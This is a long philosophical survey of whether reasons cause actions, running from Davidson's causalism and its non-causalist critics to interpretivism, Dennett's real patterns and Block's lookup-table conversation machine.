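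Deliberationism works well for a decision that someone has thought about. If Amelie wonders whether to go to Chicago, and Carol's being there settles the matter for her, then Carol is her reason and Steve isn't. But the woman who opened the window probably didn't deliberate at all. Queloz replies that a consideration can have weight for an agent without passing through her mind, if she treats it as a reason in practice and would give it if asked. Wittgenstein remarked that giving a reason sometimes means describing the way one went, and sometimes describing a way that leads to the same place by accepted rules. A bookkeeper may see at a glance that a total is wrong and only then add up the column to justify her verdict.

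A causalist will ask what makes it true that a reason weighed most, if it caused nothing. Queloz answers that, from Amelie's point of view, seeing Carol trumps the other considerations and makes the trip the thing to do, and that this is what its weight consists in, rather than any causal force. That explains why she thought she should go, but people often think they should do something and then don't, or do it later for a different reason. Amelie might decide that Carol is a good enough reason to travel, put off booking for months, and finally book on an evening when she is missing Steve. Queloz's answer therefore doesn't explain why she went, and Hempel found the same problem in Dray's account of Louis XIV.

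Patternalism also covers the woman at the window, and it matches how we find out about people's reasons. D'Oro's *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist* gives the example of Maria, who might cycle to work to lose weight or to protect the environment. If she belongs to the Green Party, recycles diligently and switches off her electrical appliances at night, we will probably conclude that she cycles for the environment. Deliberationism depends on this kind of evidence too, since we usually learn which considerations someone gave weight to from what they tell us and how well it fits the rest of their conduct.

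This account has trouble when the pattern in someone's behaviour is thin or misleading. A man who has been kind to his friend for twenty years might push him once out of a hatred that he never shows again, and the pattern would wrongly suggest a kind motive. Queloz accepts that someone might be so changeable, like the title character of Diderot's *Rameau's Nephew*, that there is no fact about why he acted as he did. He adds that Davidson has to accept this too, because Davidson thought we can attribute attitudes only to people who are largely consistent.

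William Child objects that a test that doesn't mention causes may still pick out a causal difference. Birdwatchers can tell a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its pitch and how sustained it is, but it is a garden warbler's song because a garden warbler produced it. In the same way, Maria's recycling may be evidence of what caused her to cycle. Queloz answers that this shows only that the difference between reasons could be causal, whereas Davidson needed to show that it has to be.

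That reply is fair, but the causalist still has an advantage. If the friend really pushed out of hatred, a causalist can easily say what the twenty years of kindness failed to reveal. A patternalist has to find the missing fact in the pattern. What the man actually said and did won't supply it, so it must come from what he *would* have said and done, for example if he had been sure that nobody would find out. This item on Wittgenstein's list seems different from the rest. What a person said is part of his history, but if he would have said something he never did say, we naturally ask why, and the obvious answers mention his state of mind at the time.

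Wittgenstein also thought that two explanations of an action could both be correct, even if one cited love and the other hatred. Queloz suspects that the demand for a single effective reason comes from causal theories. But causalists can also accept several reasons for an action, since an event such as a fire can have several causes.

### Placing an action in its context

The recent non-causal accounts disagree about what makes a reason explanation true. Julia Tanney's stays closest to Wittgenstein. In *Why Reasons May Not be Causes* (1995), she argues that Davidson gave no positive grounds for adding causation to an explanation that already shows why the action made sense. In *Reasons as non-causal, context-placing explanations*, she defends the Wittgensteinian view that everyday explanations do not get their power from law-governed causal relations between the things that words like "belief"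 refer to. She holds that we explain an action by placing it in a context. In her chapter in *Reasons and Causes* (2013), edited by D'Oro and Constantine Sandis, she adds that our explanations are often far richer than a belief paired with a desire. That seems true. A woman explaining why she left her husband may need a whole evening, and most of her explanation is lost if we shorten it to "she wanted to be happy and believed that leaving would help".

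Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, rejects the causal theory but thinks that placing an action in context is not enough to explain it, because a false context can also make sense of an action. If Taylor did hate Wittgenstein, the story about the steeple still makes sense of his outstretched arm, but it is wrong. Fritts directs this criticism at another non-causalist, Eric Wiland, but it also applies to Tanney unless she can say what makes one context the right one. Fritts thinks that non-causalists have to accept that explanations must be true. Otherwise Davidson's challenge would not be a challenge, since everyone agrees that a reason can make sense of an action without having caused it.

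D'Oro answers that the right context is the one that best justifies the action, given the kind of person the agent is. She once accepted an invitation to speak at a philosophy conference in Dublin, a city she had always wanted to see. When she came home, her partner Mark asked whether she'd had a nice holiday. On Davidson's account, Mark wonders which of her reasons caused her to go. D'Oro thinks he is wondering which argument for going would have been decisive for someone like her.

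On this view, the same reasons both justify an action and explain it. An agent uses them to decide what to do, and an interpreter uses them afterwards to understand what she did. D'Oro uses "justify" in a thin sense, in which the action only has to follow from the aims and beliefs that the interpreter ascribes to the agent. Mark can understand the trip without thinking that the flight was good for the climate, or even that there was a conference in Dublin.

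To decide which of several possible reasons someone acted on, D'Oro asks what they would have done if things had been different. For her own trip to a conference, she asks whether she would have gone if it had been in Sheffield, or at a hotel next to a Milan airport. Her nine-year-old daughter would not have come to the supermarket without the promise of a magazine, so the magazine was her motive. Some cases will remain tied, and D'Oro accepts that these have no answer, just as utilitarians keep their theory even though two actions sometimes produce equal happiness. She thinks causes can't break the tie because they belong to a different kind of explanation.

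Alfred Mele objects that there is a fact about why D'Oro went to Dublin even if nobody can discover it, and he thinks her account treats real people like characters in novels. The causalist in D'Oro's dialogue illustrates this with Admiral Nelson, who went on deck at Trafalgar in full uniform and medals and was shot. Historians have suggested that he wanted a glorious death, that he couldn't face the scandal waiting for him in England, or that he was just reckless. But suppose he briefly lost his memory, thought he was going for a stroll in the park, and told nobody. That could be true of Nelson without leaving any trace, but it could be true of Sherlock Holmes only if Conan Doyle had given us some reason to think so.

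D'Oro replies that people do have thoughts that fictional characters lack, but that these thoughts do not make a reason explanation correct. Mark might believe that she sincerely told herself the conference was intellectually valuable, and still suspect that she would have found this less convincing if the city had been less attractive. This is a good point about inner monologues, but causalists don't claim that people always act on the reasons they rehearse. D'Oro's own method also gives an answer about Nelson. If an officer had asked where he was going, he would have said "to the park", and that should matter if it matters what she would have done about a conference in Sheffield. But then the correct explanation of his walk depends on the state he was in that afternoon, not on which story best justifies it.

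### Purposes as basic facts

George Wilson and Scott Sehon agree with Mele that there is a fact about why someone acted, but they think it is a fact about her purpose. Their explanations are teleological, meaning that they cite the action's goal. According to *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, Wilson holds that to do something intentionally is to do it in order to achieve something. Davidson could accept this and then analyse "in order to" in terms of beliefs and desires that cause the action in the right way. The teleologist therefore has to claim that no such analysis is possible. Sehon makes this claim in defending what he calls teleological realism, the view that facts about what people aim at do not reduce to facts about causes.

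In his chapter for the collection that D'Oro and Sandis edited, Sehon argues that causalism clashes with common sense. If mental states cause our movements, he says, they must be identical with physical states. But non-physical mental states are possible, and ordinary talk about reasons doesn't rule them out. He concludes that this talk can't be about the kind of causes causalists describe. The argument is not very persuasive, because ordinary talk about water was always about H2O, even though it didn't rule out that water was an element.

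Sehon also argues that if everyday psychological explanations were causal, we could reduce everyday psychology to physical science, which we can't. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, is sympathetic to the idea that everyday psychology is distinctive, but thinks many of its explanations are causal in a different sense from those of physics. Davidson would also reject Sehon's premise, since he developed anomalous monism to show how mental events could be causes even if psychology can't be reduced to physical science.

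In Mele's well-known case against Wilson, a man is climbing a ladder to fetch his hat from a roof when Martians take control of his body. They move his limbs exactly as he means to move them, and he notices nothing. He intends these movements to get him to his hat, but he seems to have stopped acting, and the Martians seem to be doing the climbing. A causalist can say that his intention no longer causes his limbs to move. A teleologist might ask what would have happened if the man had changed his mind. If the Martians would have carried on up the ladder, the climbing was not aimed at his goal. If they would have followed every change of mind, it is less clear that he wasn't acting, because the Martians are then a bit like an artificial nerve. This answer is reasonable, but following his changes of mind sounds like a causal relation.

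Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, concluded that the two sides had reached a stalemate. Causalists could not say in causal terms what goes wrong in cases like the climber's, and teleologists had trouble accounting for what would have happened in other circumstances. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, develops the teleological view by proposing that a reason explanation cites the value the agent aimed at. This helps to explain why a goal makes an action intelligible, but when an agent has two values, the causalist can still ask which one the agent acted on, just as with two wishes.

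### Actions as parts of larger actions

Fritts wants explanations that are true or false but doesn't want to treat purposes as basic facts. She starts from an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's, in which a man is pumping poisoned water into a house to kill the Nazis who live there. He is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping, and he is pumping because he is poisoning the people in the house. Each explanation names a larger action that includes the one being explained. Michael Thompson calls this naive action theory. On this theory, a person's reason for cracking eggs is that she is making omelettes, not a desire for omelettes or a fact about them.

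Fritts sets this out as a practical syllogism, a piece of reasoning that ends in an action:

1. The agent is making omelettes.
2. Cracking eggs is part of making omelettes.
3. She cracks the eggs.

She argues that the reason explains the action because both have a place in this structure. Some explanations outside the theory of action seem to work the same way. A square peg won't go through a round hole because of their shapes, and we learn nothing more from following the peg's path. Two ice-cream sellers on a beach may end up side by side in the middle because neither could win customers by moving from there. This explains where they are without tracing how each got there.

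Fritts answers Davidson by imagining a woman who buys eggs while she has three projects under way: making omelettes for dinner, planning an Easter egg hunt, and working on a philosophy paper that needs an experiment with eggs. Any of the three could be her reason, since she believes that buying eggs would further each of them. Her actual reason is the project that *this* purchase is part of. If she has put off the experiment and isn't thinking about Easter, only the omelettes qualify.

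Buying the eggs can be part of making omelettes even if the shopper never cooks them, so the result can't be what makes it so. Fritts compares a builder, Anaya, who was building a house even though she ended up with something closer to a large crate, with leaning walls, a roof full of holes, and no doors or windows. Sehon would say that the agent's aim is a basic fact, whereas Fritts appeals to what the agent would do in other circumstances. If the shopper's partner phoned to say that he no longer wanted omelettes, she would put the eggs back. If someone asked about her experiment, she would say that she should get round to it this year.

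The philosopher Sarah Paul asked what makes such claims about what someone would do in other circumstances true. We expect the shopper to put the eggs back if her partner phones because we think something in her is controlling what she does, and this looks like a causal explanation. Fritts replies that standard theories of "if" statements do not mention causes. On David Lewis's theory, for example, we consider the possible situation in which the partner phones but the laws of nature and particular facts are otherwise as close as possible to the actual ones, and ask whether she puts the eggs back. Fritts is right about the theory, but the facts we hold fixed include the state of her brain, and the laws determine what a brain in that state will do when the phone rings. Fritts may be able to avoid the word "cause", but she hasn't identified anything other than causes that would make the claim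 true.

Backup reasons are a harder problem for Fritts. Suppose someone goes to an egg stall because she is attracted to the man who runs it. She also plans to make omelettes, and would have gone even if she had known he was away. This suggests that the stallholder wasn't her reason. Fritts replies that this comparison changes too much. The omelettes are only a candidate reason in the actual situation, so they should remain only a candidate in the most similar situation without the stallholder, and there she would stay at home. But to make that comparison, we must already know which of her reasons was only a candidate, which is what the comparison was meant to tell us. Davidson's account does better here, because on it the attraction caused her to go, and the omelette plan would have caused her to go if the attraction hadn't.

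### Rules and meanings in the human sciences

Long before these exchanges, non-causalists had another reason to think that human action needs its own kind of explanation. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey had contrasted explaining nature with understanding people, and this contrast reappeared in Britain around 1960 in a series of short books that Davidson called a "neo-Wittgensteinian current of small red books". Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, argues that Davidson dismissed them too quickly. Davidson was right that a logical connection between a reason and an action does not rule out a causal one. But the books also claimed that reasons explain by pointing to non-causal relations, and Sandis thinks this claim survives Davidson's objection.

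Peter Winch made the claim about society as a whole in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He held that acting on a reason means following a rule of some kind, so to understand why people act we have to learn the norms of their culture. Collingwood, by contrast, wanted historians to think the same thoughts as the people they study. A medieval knight simply saw his lady in terms of courtly love, whereas a historian needs years of research to see her that way, and will never quite see her as he did. Winch thought the historian has to know what counted as a service, an insult or a vow, but doesn't need to see the lady as the knight did.

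The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971) that social practices partly consist of how the participants understand themselves. People can vote only if they have some idea of the difference between choosing and being forced. Negotiation, as we know it, requires parties who see themselves as separate and free to walk away. Taylor contrasted this with traditional Japanese villages, where people reportedly valued unanimous decisions highly. A researcher who recorded only who raised a hand and who spoke would miss this difference in how the participants understood themselves.

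We can't interpret these meanings one at a time. A reader understands a sentence in light of the whole text, but knows the text only through its sentences. Philosophers call this the hermeneutic circle. Someone who thinks two villagers are bargaining will hear a remark as an offer, while someone who thinks they are performing a ritual will hear it as a greeting. Taylor held that no interpretation-free data can settle such a dispute. If another person doesn't see what I see, I can only offer more interpretations, and one of us may have to change before we can agree. He concluded that the human sciences cannot meet the standards of verification that people associate with the natural sciences.

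The Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal disagreed in "Hermeneutics and the Hypothetico-Deductive Method" (1979). He argued that interpreters, like other inquirers, propose a hypothesis, work out what else should be true if it is right, and check. His example was a strange passenger in Ibsen's play *Peer Gynt*. Critics have taken the passenger for dread, death or the devil, and each reading has to fit the rest of the play, including the passenger's later remark that nobody dies in the middle of the fifth act. When a reading doesn't fit, we revise it or reconsider the lines that conflict with it. The circle of part and whole then looks much like the way inquirers ordinarily adjust theories and observations to one another.

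Wittgenstein's example fits Føllesdal's view, because we can test the hypothesis that Taylor was pointing. If he was, there should have been something to point at, and he should have been horrified by the splash. Judging whether he looked horrified takes some interpretation, as Charles Taylor would insist, but checking whether the steeple is visible from the path doesn't. So understanding people doesn't seem to need a method of its own. This removes one argument that reasons can't be causes, but it doesn't show that they are. We can also test a hypothesis about what a word in a dead language means, and a word's meaning doesn't cause anything.

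The point about rules is better, but it answers a different question from Davidson's. The rules of a committee explain why raising a hand counts as a vote, but not why a member who agreed with the motion, and also wanted to please the chair, raised hers. Sandis concedes this and accepts Hempel's objection to explanations of Dray's kind.

Sandis's own solution is to separate questions that Davidson treated as one. He follows R. S. Peters, who distinguished a person's own reason for doing something from *the* reason why they did it. If someone asks for my reason for putting on rubber gloves, I can say that I was about to wash the dishes. Sandis thinks my reason may not explain why the event of my putting them on occurred, which is arguably a different question.

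### Causal explanations without causal reasons

Even if non-causalists can meet Davidson's challenge, Queloz thinks they are most vulnerable to a simpler argument, which he calls the Master Argument. A reason explanation explains why something happened, and only a causal explanation can do that, so reason explanations are causal. Anyone who denies the first premise has to say what else a reason explanation explains. If someone denies the second by offering a non-causal explanation of an event, we can always ask why the event occurred when and how it did, and the answer will tell us something about its causes.

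Queloz accepts the argument but denies that reasons are causes. Risjord held the reverse, that reasons are causes but reason explanations aren't causal. Queloz begins from Davidson's point that whether a cause explains its effect depends on how we describe the cause.

He then distinguishes two senses of "causal explanation". In the narrow sense, an explanation has to name the event that was the cause, or at least point to it. "The ice melted because the temperature rose" does this, and so does "because someone opened the fridge". In the wide sense, an explanation only has to mention a feature of the situation that is relevant because of its connection with the cause. We can explain a crash by saying that the driver was drunk, even if we don't know what happened just before it. We can also say that a glass broke because it was fragile. The cause was a blow, and the glass's fragility helps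 explain why the blow broke it.

Queloz treats reasons in the same way. Taylor's reason for stretching out his arm was a consideration, something about the steeple, and considerations aren't causes. But he believed that the steeple would please Wittgenstein, and he wanted to please him. These facts about Taylor make it intelligible why noticing the steeple caused him to stretch out his arm, just as the glass's fragility makes it intelligible why the blow broke it. We don't have to think of his belief as an object in his brain. Davidson also denied that beliefs were such objects, and said that the causes are usually changes in a person's attitudes, which we often don't mention.

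Wittgensteinians who object mainly to the picture of reasons as hidden machinery should be happy with this reconciliation. They would have to accept that reasons are what we believe and not our believing it, which some philosophers doubt. The way people talk gives the idea some support, since we say "because the room is stuffy" more often than "because I believe the room is stuffy". But Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, argues that such explanations do not show that reasons are non-psychological. The reconciliation could still work without this premise, because a causalist who thinks that reasons are mental states can also treat them as features that explain without being events.

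It is less clear that Queloz can keep everything he says about Davidson's challenge. He argues earlier in the same paper that we can say what makes one reason the operative one without appealing to causation. But if reason explanations are causal in the wide sense, causes help to decide which of them are true. Suppose that a drunk driver crashed because a tyre burst, and would have crashed even if sober. His drunkenness doesn't explain the crash, because it played no part in how the crash came about. In the same way, if Taylor wanted to please Wittgenstein and also hated him, the wish to please explains the movement only if it had something to do with the steeple's effect on his arm.

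The wide sense of causal explanation doesn't give causalists everything they wanted either, because it doesn't tell us which causal explanations are also reason explanations. The climber's wish to be rid of the weight explains, in the wide sense, why his thought of letting go made his hand slip. This causal explanation cites a desire, but it doesn't give a reason for which he did anything. A non-causalist can fairly say that to tell the two kinds of explanation apart, we have to look at what he was trying to do.

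D'Oro would reject the Master Argument at its first step. On her view, Mark isn't asking why an event occurred, so it doesn't matter that only causes could explain the event. She may be right that people sometimes ask only what someone saw in a course of action. But Mark had been left to do the school run, and he probably also wanted to know whether his partner would have stayed at home if the conference had been in Sheffield.

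## Interpretivism: beliefs and desires as patterns an interpreter finds

Causalists and non-causalists disagree about how the woman's desire for air explains her opening the window, but both usually assume that she wanted air. Interpretivists say this is true because attributing the desire to her makes good sense of what she says and does, or would do in other circumstances. On their view, her brain makes this behaviour possible, but no part of it has to be the desire for air.

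The two best-known interpretivists are Davidson and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Davidson is a surprising member of this group because he argued that reasons are causes. Dennett treated beliefs and desires as patterns that let us predict what people will do.

### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a man whose language is completely unfamiliar to her. She has no dictionary and doesn't know what he believes or wants. Davidson's teacher W. V. O. Quine had already imagined a translator in this position, and Davidson called his own version radical interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that he wanted to know what would be enough for understanding a speaker, and made no claim about what goes on in interpreters' minds. Nor is radical interpretation an account of how people actually learn languages.

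The interpreter has to know what the man means to find out what he believes, and vice versa. Davidson lets her start from which sentences the man holds true, and when, because she can tell that he accepts a sentence before she knows what it means. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson calls holding a sentence true "the vector of two forces", because it depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes.

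To separate the two, she provisionally assumes that he is right about obvious things. Suppose he says "gavagai" only when rabbits run past. She guesses that he is talking about rabbits and tries the guess on longer sentences containing the same word, since the word should contribute the same meaning to each. Once she understands enough of these sentences, she can discover that he is sometimes wrong, for example that he mistakes hares for rabbits in poor light. She then corrects her account of his beliefs, which may change some of the meanings she has assigned, and keeps revising until further changes no longer improve the overall interpretation.

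Davidson calls the interpreter's policy the principle of charity. It requires her to find the man's beliefs reasonably coherent, so that if he believes it is cold and wet, he also believes it is cold. It also requires her to take his simplest beliefs to be about the things that cause them, so if rabbits regularly cause a certain belief in him, she takes that belief to be about rabbits.

Davidson argues that a charitable interpreter has to start by crediting the man with her own opinions, because without some assumption about what he believes she can't begin to work out what he means. She can still find him mistaken where she can explain the mistake. But two people can disagree about rabbits only if they agree about enough for both to be talking about rabbits. This is a good argument that no interpreter could find someone wrong about nearly everything. Whether he could still *be* wrong about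 nearly everything depends on whether there is more to his beliefs than an interpreter could find.

Davidson's own example involves two English speakers watching a boat. Ketches and yawls both have a tall mast with a shorter one behind it. On a ketch the shorter mast stands in front of the rudder, and on a yawl it stands behind the rudder. A ketch sails by and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. Both assignments fit what he said, but they lead us to expect different things later:

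| | He mistook the boat | He uses the word differently |
|---|---|---|
| What he means by "yawl" | A yawl | A ketch |
| What he believes about the boat | That it is a yawl, which is false | That it is a ketch, which is true |
| What he says when he sees both masts clearly | "Oh, it's a ketch" | "Yes, a yawl" |
| What he draws if you ask for a yawl | A short mast behind the rudder | A short mast in front of the rudder |

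If the speaker sees the masts clearly, still says "yawl", and draws a ketch, the better conclusion is that he uses the word differently. You could still insist that he mistook the boat, but you would need further assumptions, such as that his eyesight is worse than you thought and that he can't draw. His later behaviour helps you decide between the two interpretations only in combination with everything else you attribute to him.

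What we take someone to believe depends on what we take them to want, and vice versa. If a woman opens a window, we might conclude that she wants air and believes an open window lets it in. Her action fits equally well with wanting a stuffier room and believing that open windows keep air out. To rule out the second interpretation, we need to know what else she does, such as whether she shuts the window when the room gets too fresh.

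So far this is a method for finding out what people believe and want. Interpretivism adds that there is nothing else to find out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Davidson's remark that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is "all there is to learn". They also report William Child's distinction between two forms of the view. On the stronger, constitutive form, believing that it is raining consists in being interpretable as believing it. On the weaker, non-constitutive form, people have a belief exactly when a suitable interpreter could attribute it to them, but this need not be what makes it true that they have it.

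### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett approached belief through prediction. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, describes the three stances that Dennett thought we can take towards anything whose behaviour we want to predict. With a chess computer, we could take the physical stance and work out from the laws of physics what each circuit will do. We could take the design stance, assume that the machine works as its makers intended, and predict that pressing the reset button will start a new game. Or we could take the intentional stance, treat the machine as a rational agent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and expect it to make the best move it can find.

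The intentional stance also works with animals. If a dehydrated animal can see a pool, we attribute to it a desire to drink and a belief that the pool contains water, and predict that it will go there, unless we think it has also seen a predator. Physical predictions are more reliable in principle, but nobody could work them out in time for anything as complicated as an animal. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great detail by taking the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

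In an example from 1978, a programmer complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark would help anyone playing against the program. But the program contained no instruction to do this, and nothing else in it represented the idea. The tendency might have come from rules about other things, such as a rule favouring positions in which the pieces can reach more squares. Frankish stresses that, on Dennett's view, an attitude may be wholly implicit in how a system works until an interpreter puts it into words.

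Jerry Fodor, the leading representationalist, thought that having a belief requires an internal state that carries the belief's content and plays its causal role. For Fodor, these states are sentences in a "language of thought" in the brain. A representationalist could say that bringing the queen out early is a habit of the program, not something it believes or wants. The possible moves it stores and compares would be better candidates for the contents of its beliefs. The example therefore shows that an attribution can be useful without a matching inner state, but representationalists can still deny that the attribution is literally true.

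### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to say what makes such attributions more than convenient. He used the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, on which a series is random if no description of it is much shorter than listing every item. Otherwise it contains a pattern. Take these hundred letters, in groups of ten:

```
XXXXXOOXOO XXXXXOOOOO XXOXXOOOOO XXXXXOOOOO XXXXXOOOOO
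XXXXXOOOOO XXXXXOXOOO XXXXXOOOOO XXXXXOOOOO XXXXXOOOOO
```

They are five Xs followed by five Os, ten times over, with mistakes in the eighth, twenty-third and sixty-seventh places. We can write this pattern as 10(5X5O) and add as much as we like about the mistakes:

| Description | Characters used | Characters saved | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full list | 100 | 0 | None |
| 10(5X5O)8,23,67 | 15 | 85 | None |
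| 10(5X5O)3% | 10 | 90 | Three, in unknown places |
| 10(5X5O) | 8 | 92 | Three, without warning |

Dennett counts in bits, which is fairer because a digit carries more information than a choice between X and O. The descriptions use sixteen characters (the ten digits, X, O, two brackets, a comma and a percentage sign), so each character takes four bits. The full list takes 100 bits, the exact description 60 and the shortest one 32. If we changed a random half of the letters, listing the exceptions would take more bits than listing the whole sequence, and the pattern would be gone.

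Which description we should use depends on what we want it for. One person betting on the next letter might ignore the errors and bet quickly, while another might study them and bet more accurately but less often, and both could get rich. But whether there is a pattern doesn't depend on what we want. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

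His next example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. One rule determines each cell's next state. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid and keep returning to their original shape. With enough of these parts, someone could in principle build a computer on the grid and program it to play chess. An observer who knew only the rule could predict everything that happened, but she would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that the cells were playing chess could just work out White's best move. Her predictions would sometimes fail, because the program might blunder or stray cells might collide with it, but they would take far less work.

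The physics of the Game of Life is simple and complete, and nothing in the game is hidden. An observer could know every physical fact about it and still overlook the chess pattern, so the pattern isn't a substitute for physical facts the observer has yet to discover.

### Whether finding the pattern explains anything

A short description may not explain what it describes. "10(5X5O)" lets us predict the next letter but doesn't explain why that letter comes next. If "she wanted air" is only shorthand for how the woman behaves, it doesn't explain why she opened the window, just as "pyrexia", the medical word for fever, doesn't explain why someone has a fever.

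Dennett thinks such descriptions do explain behaviour, because they capture generalizations that hold across very different physical causes. In an earlier essay, he imagined Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker ordering shares over the telephone, including how his fingers will move and his vocal cords will vibrate. He argued that they would still miss something real if they didn't see that he could have placed the same order with different movements and sounds, and that the market would have reacted the same way.

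Dennett gives a simpler case in *Real Patterns*. A restaurant puts a sign reading "Free Lunch" in its window and draws a crowd. The sign's meaning matters far more than its colour or lettering, and the same sign would attract fewer people in Tokyo than in New York. He concludes that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power, and that philosophers deny this only because they take all their examples of causation from physics and chemistry.

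Prediction alone doesn't support that conclusion. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but nobody can prevent the storm by holding the needle still. The restaurant example is more convincing because we can change what the sign means, keep the lettering much the same, and see whether the crowd changes. If people's behaviour depends on their beliefs in this way, citing the beliefs explains the behaviour. Finding a short description isn't enough to show this dependence.

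Dennett's critics also accused him of treating beliefs as useful fictions, partly because he compared them to centres of gravity. The philosopher Peter Smith objected that the Earth and the Moon do not really attract each other as two points, although it is convenient to calculate as if they did. Dennett replied by defining his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he had ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but there is no reason to care about it. We take centres of gravity seriously because they help us describe real forces, and he thinks beliefs deserve the same treatment because they help us describe real patterns in behaviour. Astrologers find patterns too, but these do not predict events well enough for anyone to have got rich by betting on them.

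This is a fair answer to the charge that beliefs are made up, since nobody could bet successfully on a pattern that wasn't there. But it doesn't settle how real beliefs are. Millhouse (2021) finds Dennett's commitment to realism unclear and proposes a stricter test: a system really has a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's physical states into that pattern. This would exclude interpretations in which the pattern comes entirely from the translation, such as treating a rock as a chess player by using a long list that pairs each of its states with a move.

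Fodor thought that the pattern we see dimly in people's behaviour must exist more clearly in their brains, and that errors and accidents obscure it in what they do. Dennett answered with a picture of black and white bars with fairly sharp edges. He had made it from blurred clusters of dots by repeatedly picking small groups at random and giving every dot in a group the colour of the majority, so there was no sharper original behind the bars. The example shows that Fodor's explanation isn't the only possible one, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about people.

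### Thermostats and stored conversations

We can predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is colder. Frankish describes two limits that Dennett placed on such attributions. We should take the intentional stance only when it gives us predictive power that we couldn't feasibly get otherwise, and we shouldn't attribute more specific contents than we need. Anyone who knows how a thermostat works can predict it from its design, without the intentional stance. If it has beliefs, they can't be about rooms, because the same device might control a fish tank. At most, it believes that some unspecified thing has too much of some unspecified property.

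But restricting beliefs to things we can't feasibly predict otherwise causes a problem. Dennett's Martians could predict people from physics alone, and it would be odd if whether people had beliefs depended on who was predicting them. Dennett therefore has to say that the pattern in people's behaviour exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions. But then a thermostat's behaviour has a small pattern too. He accepts this, and thinks any line between real believers and things we merely treat as believers would be arbitrary. The difference is one of degree, since attributing beliefs to a person makes them much easier to predict, but barely helps with a thermostat.

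Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* presents a harder case. Block uses "psychologism" for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this doctrine, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation although only one was intelligent. His example is a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length and kept those in which one party talks sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on.

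Nobody could build this machine. If the judge could choose among a thousand remarks at each of thirty turns, the table would have to cover 10^90 sequences, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If being interpretable is all it takes to have beliefs, then a machine that an interpreter would find as sensible as a person has beliefs, however it produces its answers. Most people find that hard to accept, because the programmers seem to have done all the thinking.

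An interpretivist could deny that the machine would behave like a person. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, reveals its lack of intelligence. For example, it could not answer questions about this morning's news, which its programmers could not have known. But Block could restrict the conversation to topics on which nothing has changed since the machine was programmed, and it would still seem to be only looking up its answers.

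The alternative is to add a condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Child's distinction between pure interpretivism, on which being interpretable is enough for having beliefs, and supplemented interpretivism, which adds a further condition. Dennett's requirement that the intentional stance do better than the other stances is one such condition, but it doesn't obviously exclude Block's machine, because nobody could predict its answers by searching the table. To exclude the machine, we need a condition on inner workings, such as that the same internal resources contribute to many different answers. In Block's machine, deleting one stored conversation leaves all the others unchanged, whereas a person who forgets that Paris is in France will answer many questions differently.

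Accepting a condition like this means giving up the idea that an interpreter who knew everything about a system's behaviour would know whether it had beliefs. That seems justified, because if a system stores each answer as a separate entry, no belief accounts for several answers together. The condition doesn't commit us to Fodor's view that beliefs involve sentences in the brain.

### When two interpretations fit equally well

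Charity and evidence may leave more than one good interpretation of the same person. Davidson didn't think this made beliefs unreal. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, but these are the same temperature. He thought two interpreters could similarly assign different beliefs and meanings and still capture the same overall pattern.

Dennett thinks the comparison with temperature makes the problem look too easy, because two interpreters can make different predictions about the same person, whereas Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers never disagree about whether water will freeze. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who agree about most of the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella but sometimes make different predictions. Suppose each makes a hundred. They agree and are right eighty times, and agree and are wrong six times. They disagree in the other fourteen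 cases, and each is right in seven of those, so each is right 87 times in total. If there is no pattern in their failures that either could use to improve, Dennett says, nothing deeper makes one interpretation true and the other false.

Even a dramatic event need not settle a disagreement between interpreters. If Ella kills herself, as Brown but not Jones predicted, Jones can treat this as one of his expected errors, just as Brown did when Ella ordered steak instead of lobster. Dennett admits that a close look at Ella in her last moments would have favoured Brown's prediction, but he thinks that someone who looks that closely has abandoned the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. This is the least convincing part of his argument, because if details of Ella's inner workings show that she had decided to act, it is hard to see why they aren't evidence about what she intended.

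### Whether an interpretivist can be a causalist

Davidson's interpretivism seems to conflict with his causalism. A cause has to be distinct from its effect. But if wanting air consists in a pattern of behaviour, and opening the window is part of that pattern, the woman's desire doesn't seem distinct from what it caused.

Davidson can reply, as he did to the logical-connection argument, that the connection holds between descriptions, not between events. Some descriptions depend on what happens later. When the shot that killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand was fired, nobody could have described it as the start of a world war, but it still killed him. Interpretation also involves causes from the beginning, because an interpreter following the principle of charity takes a person's simplest beliefs to be about what causes them.

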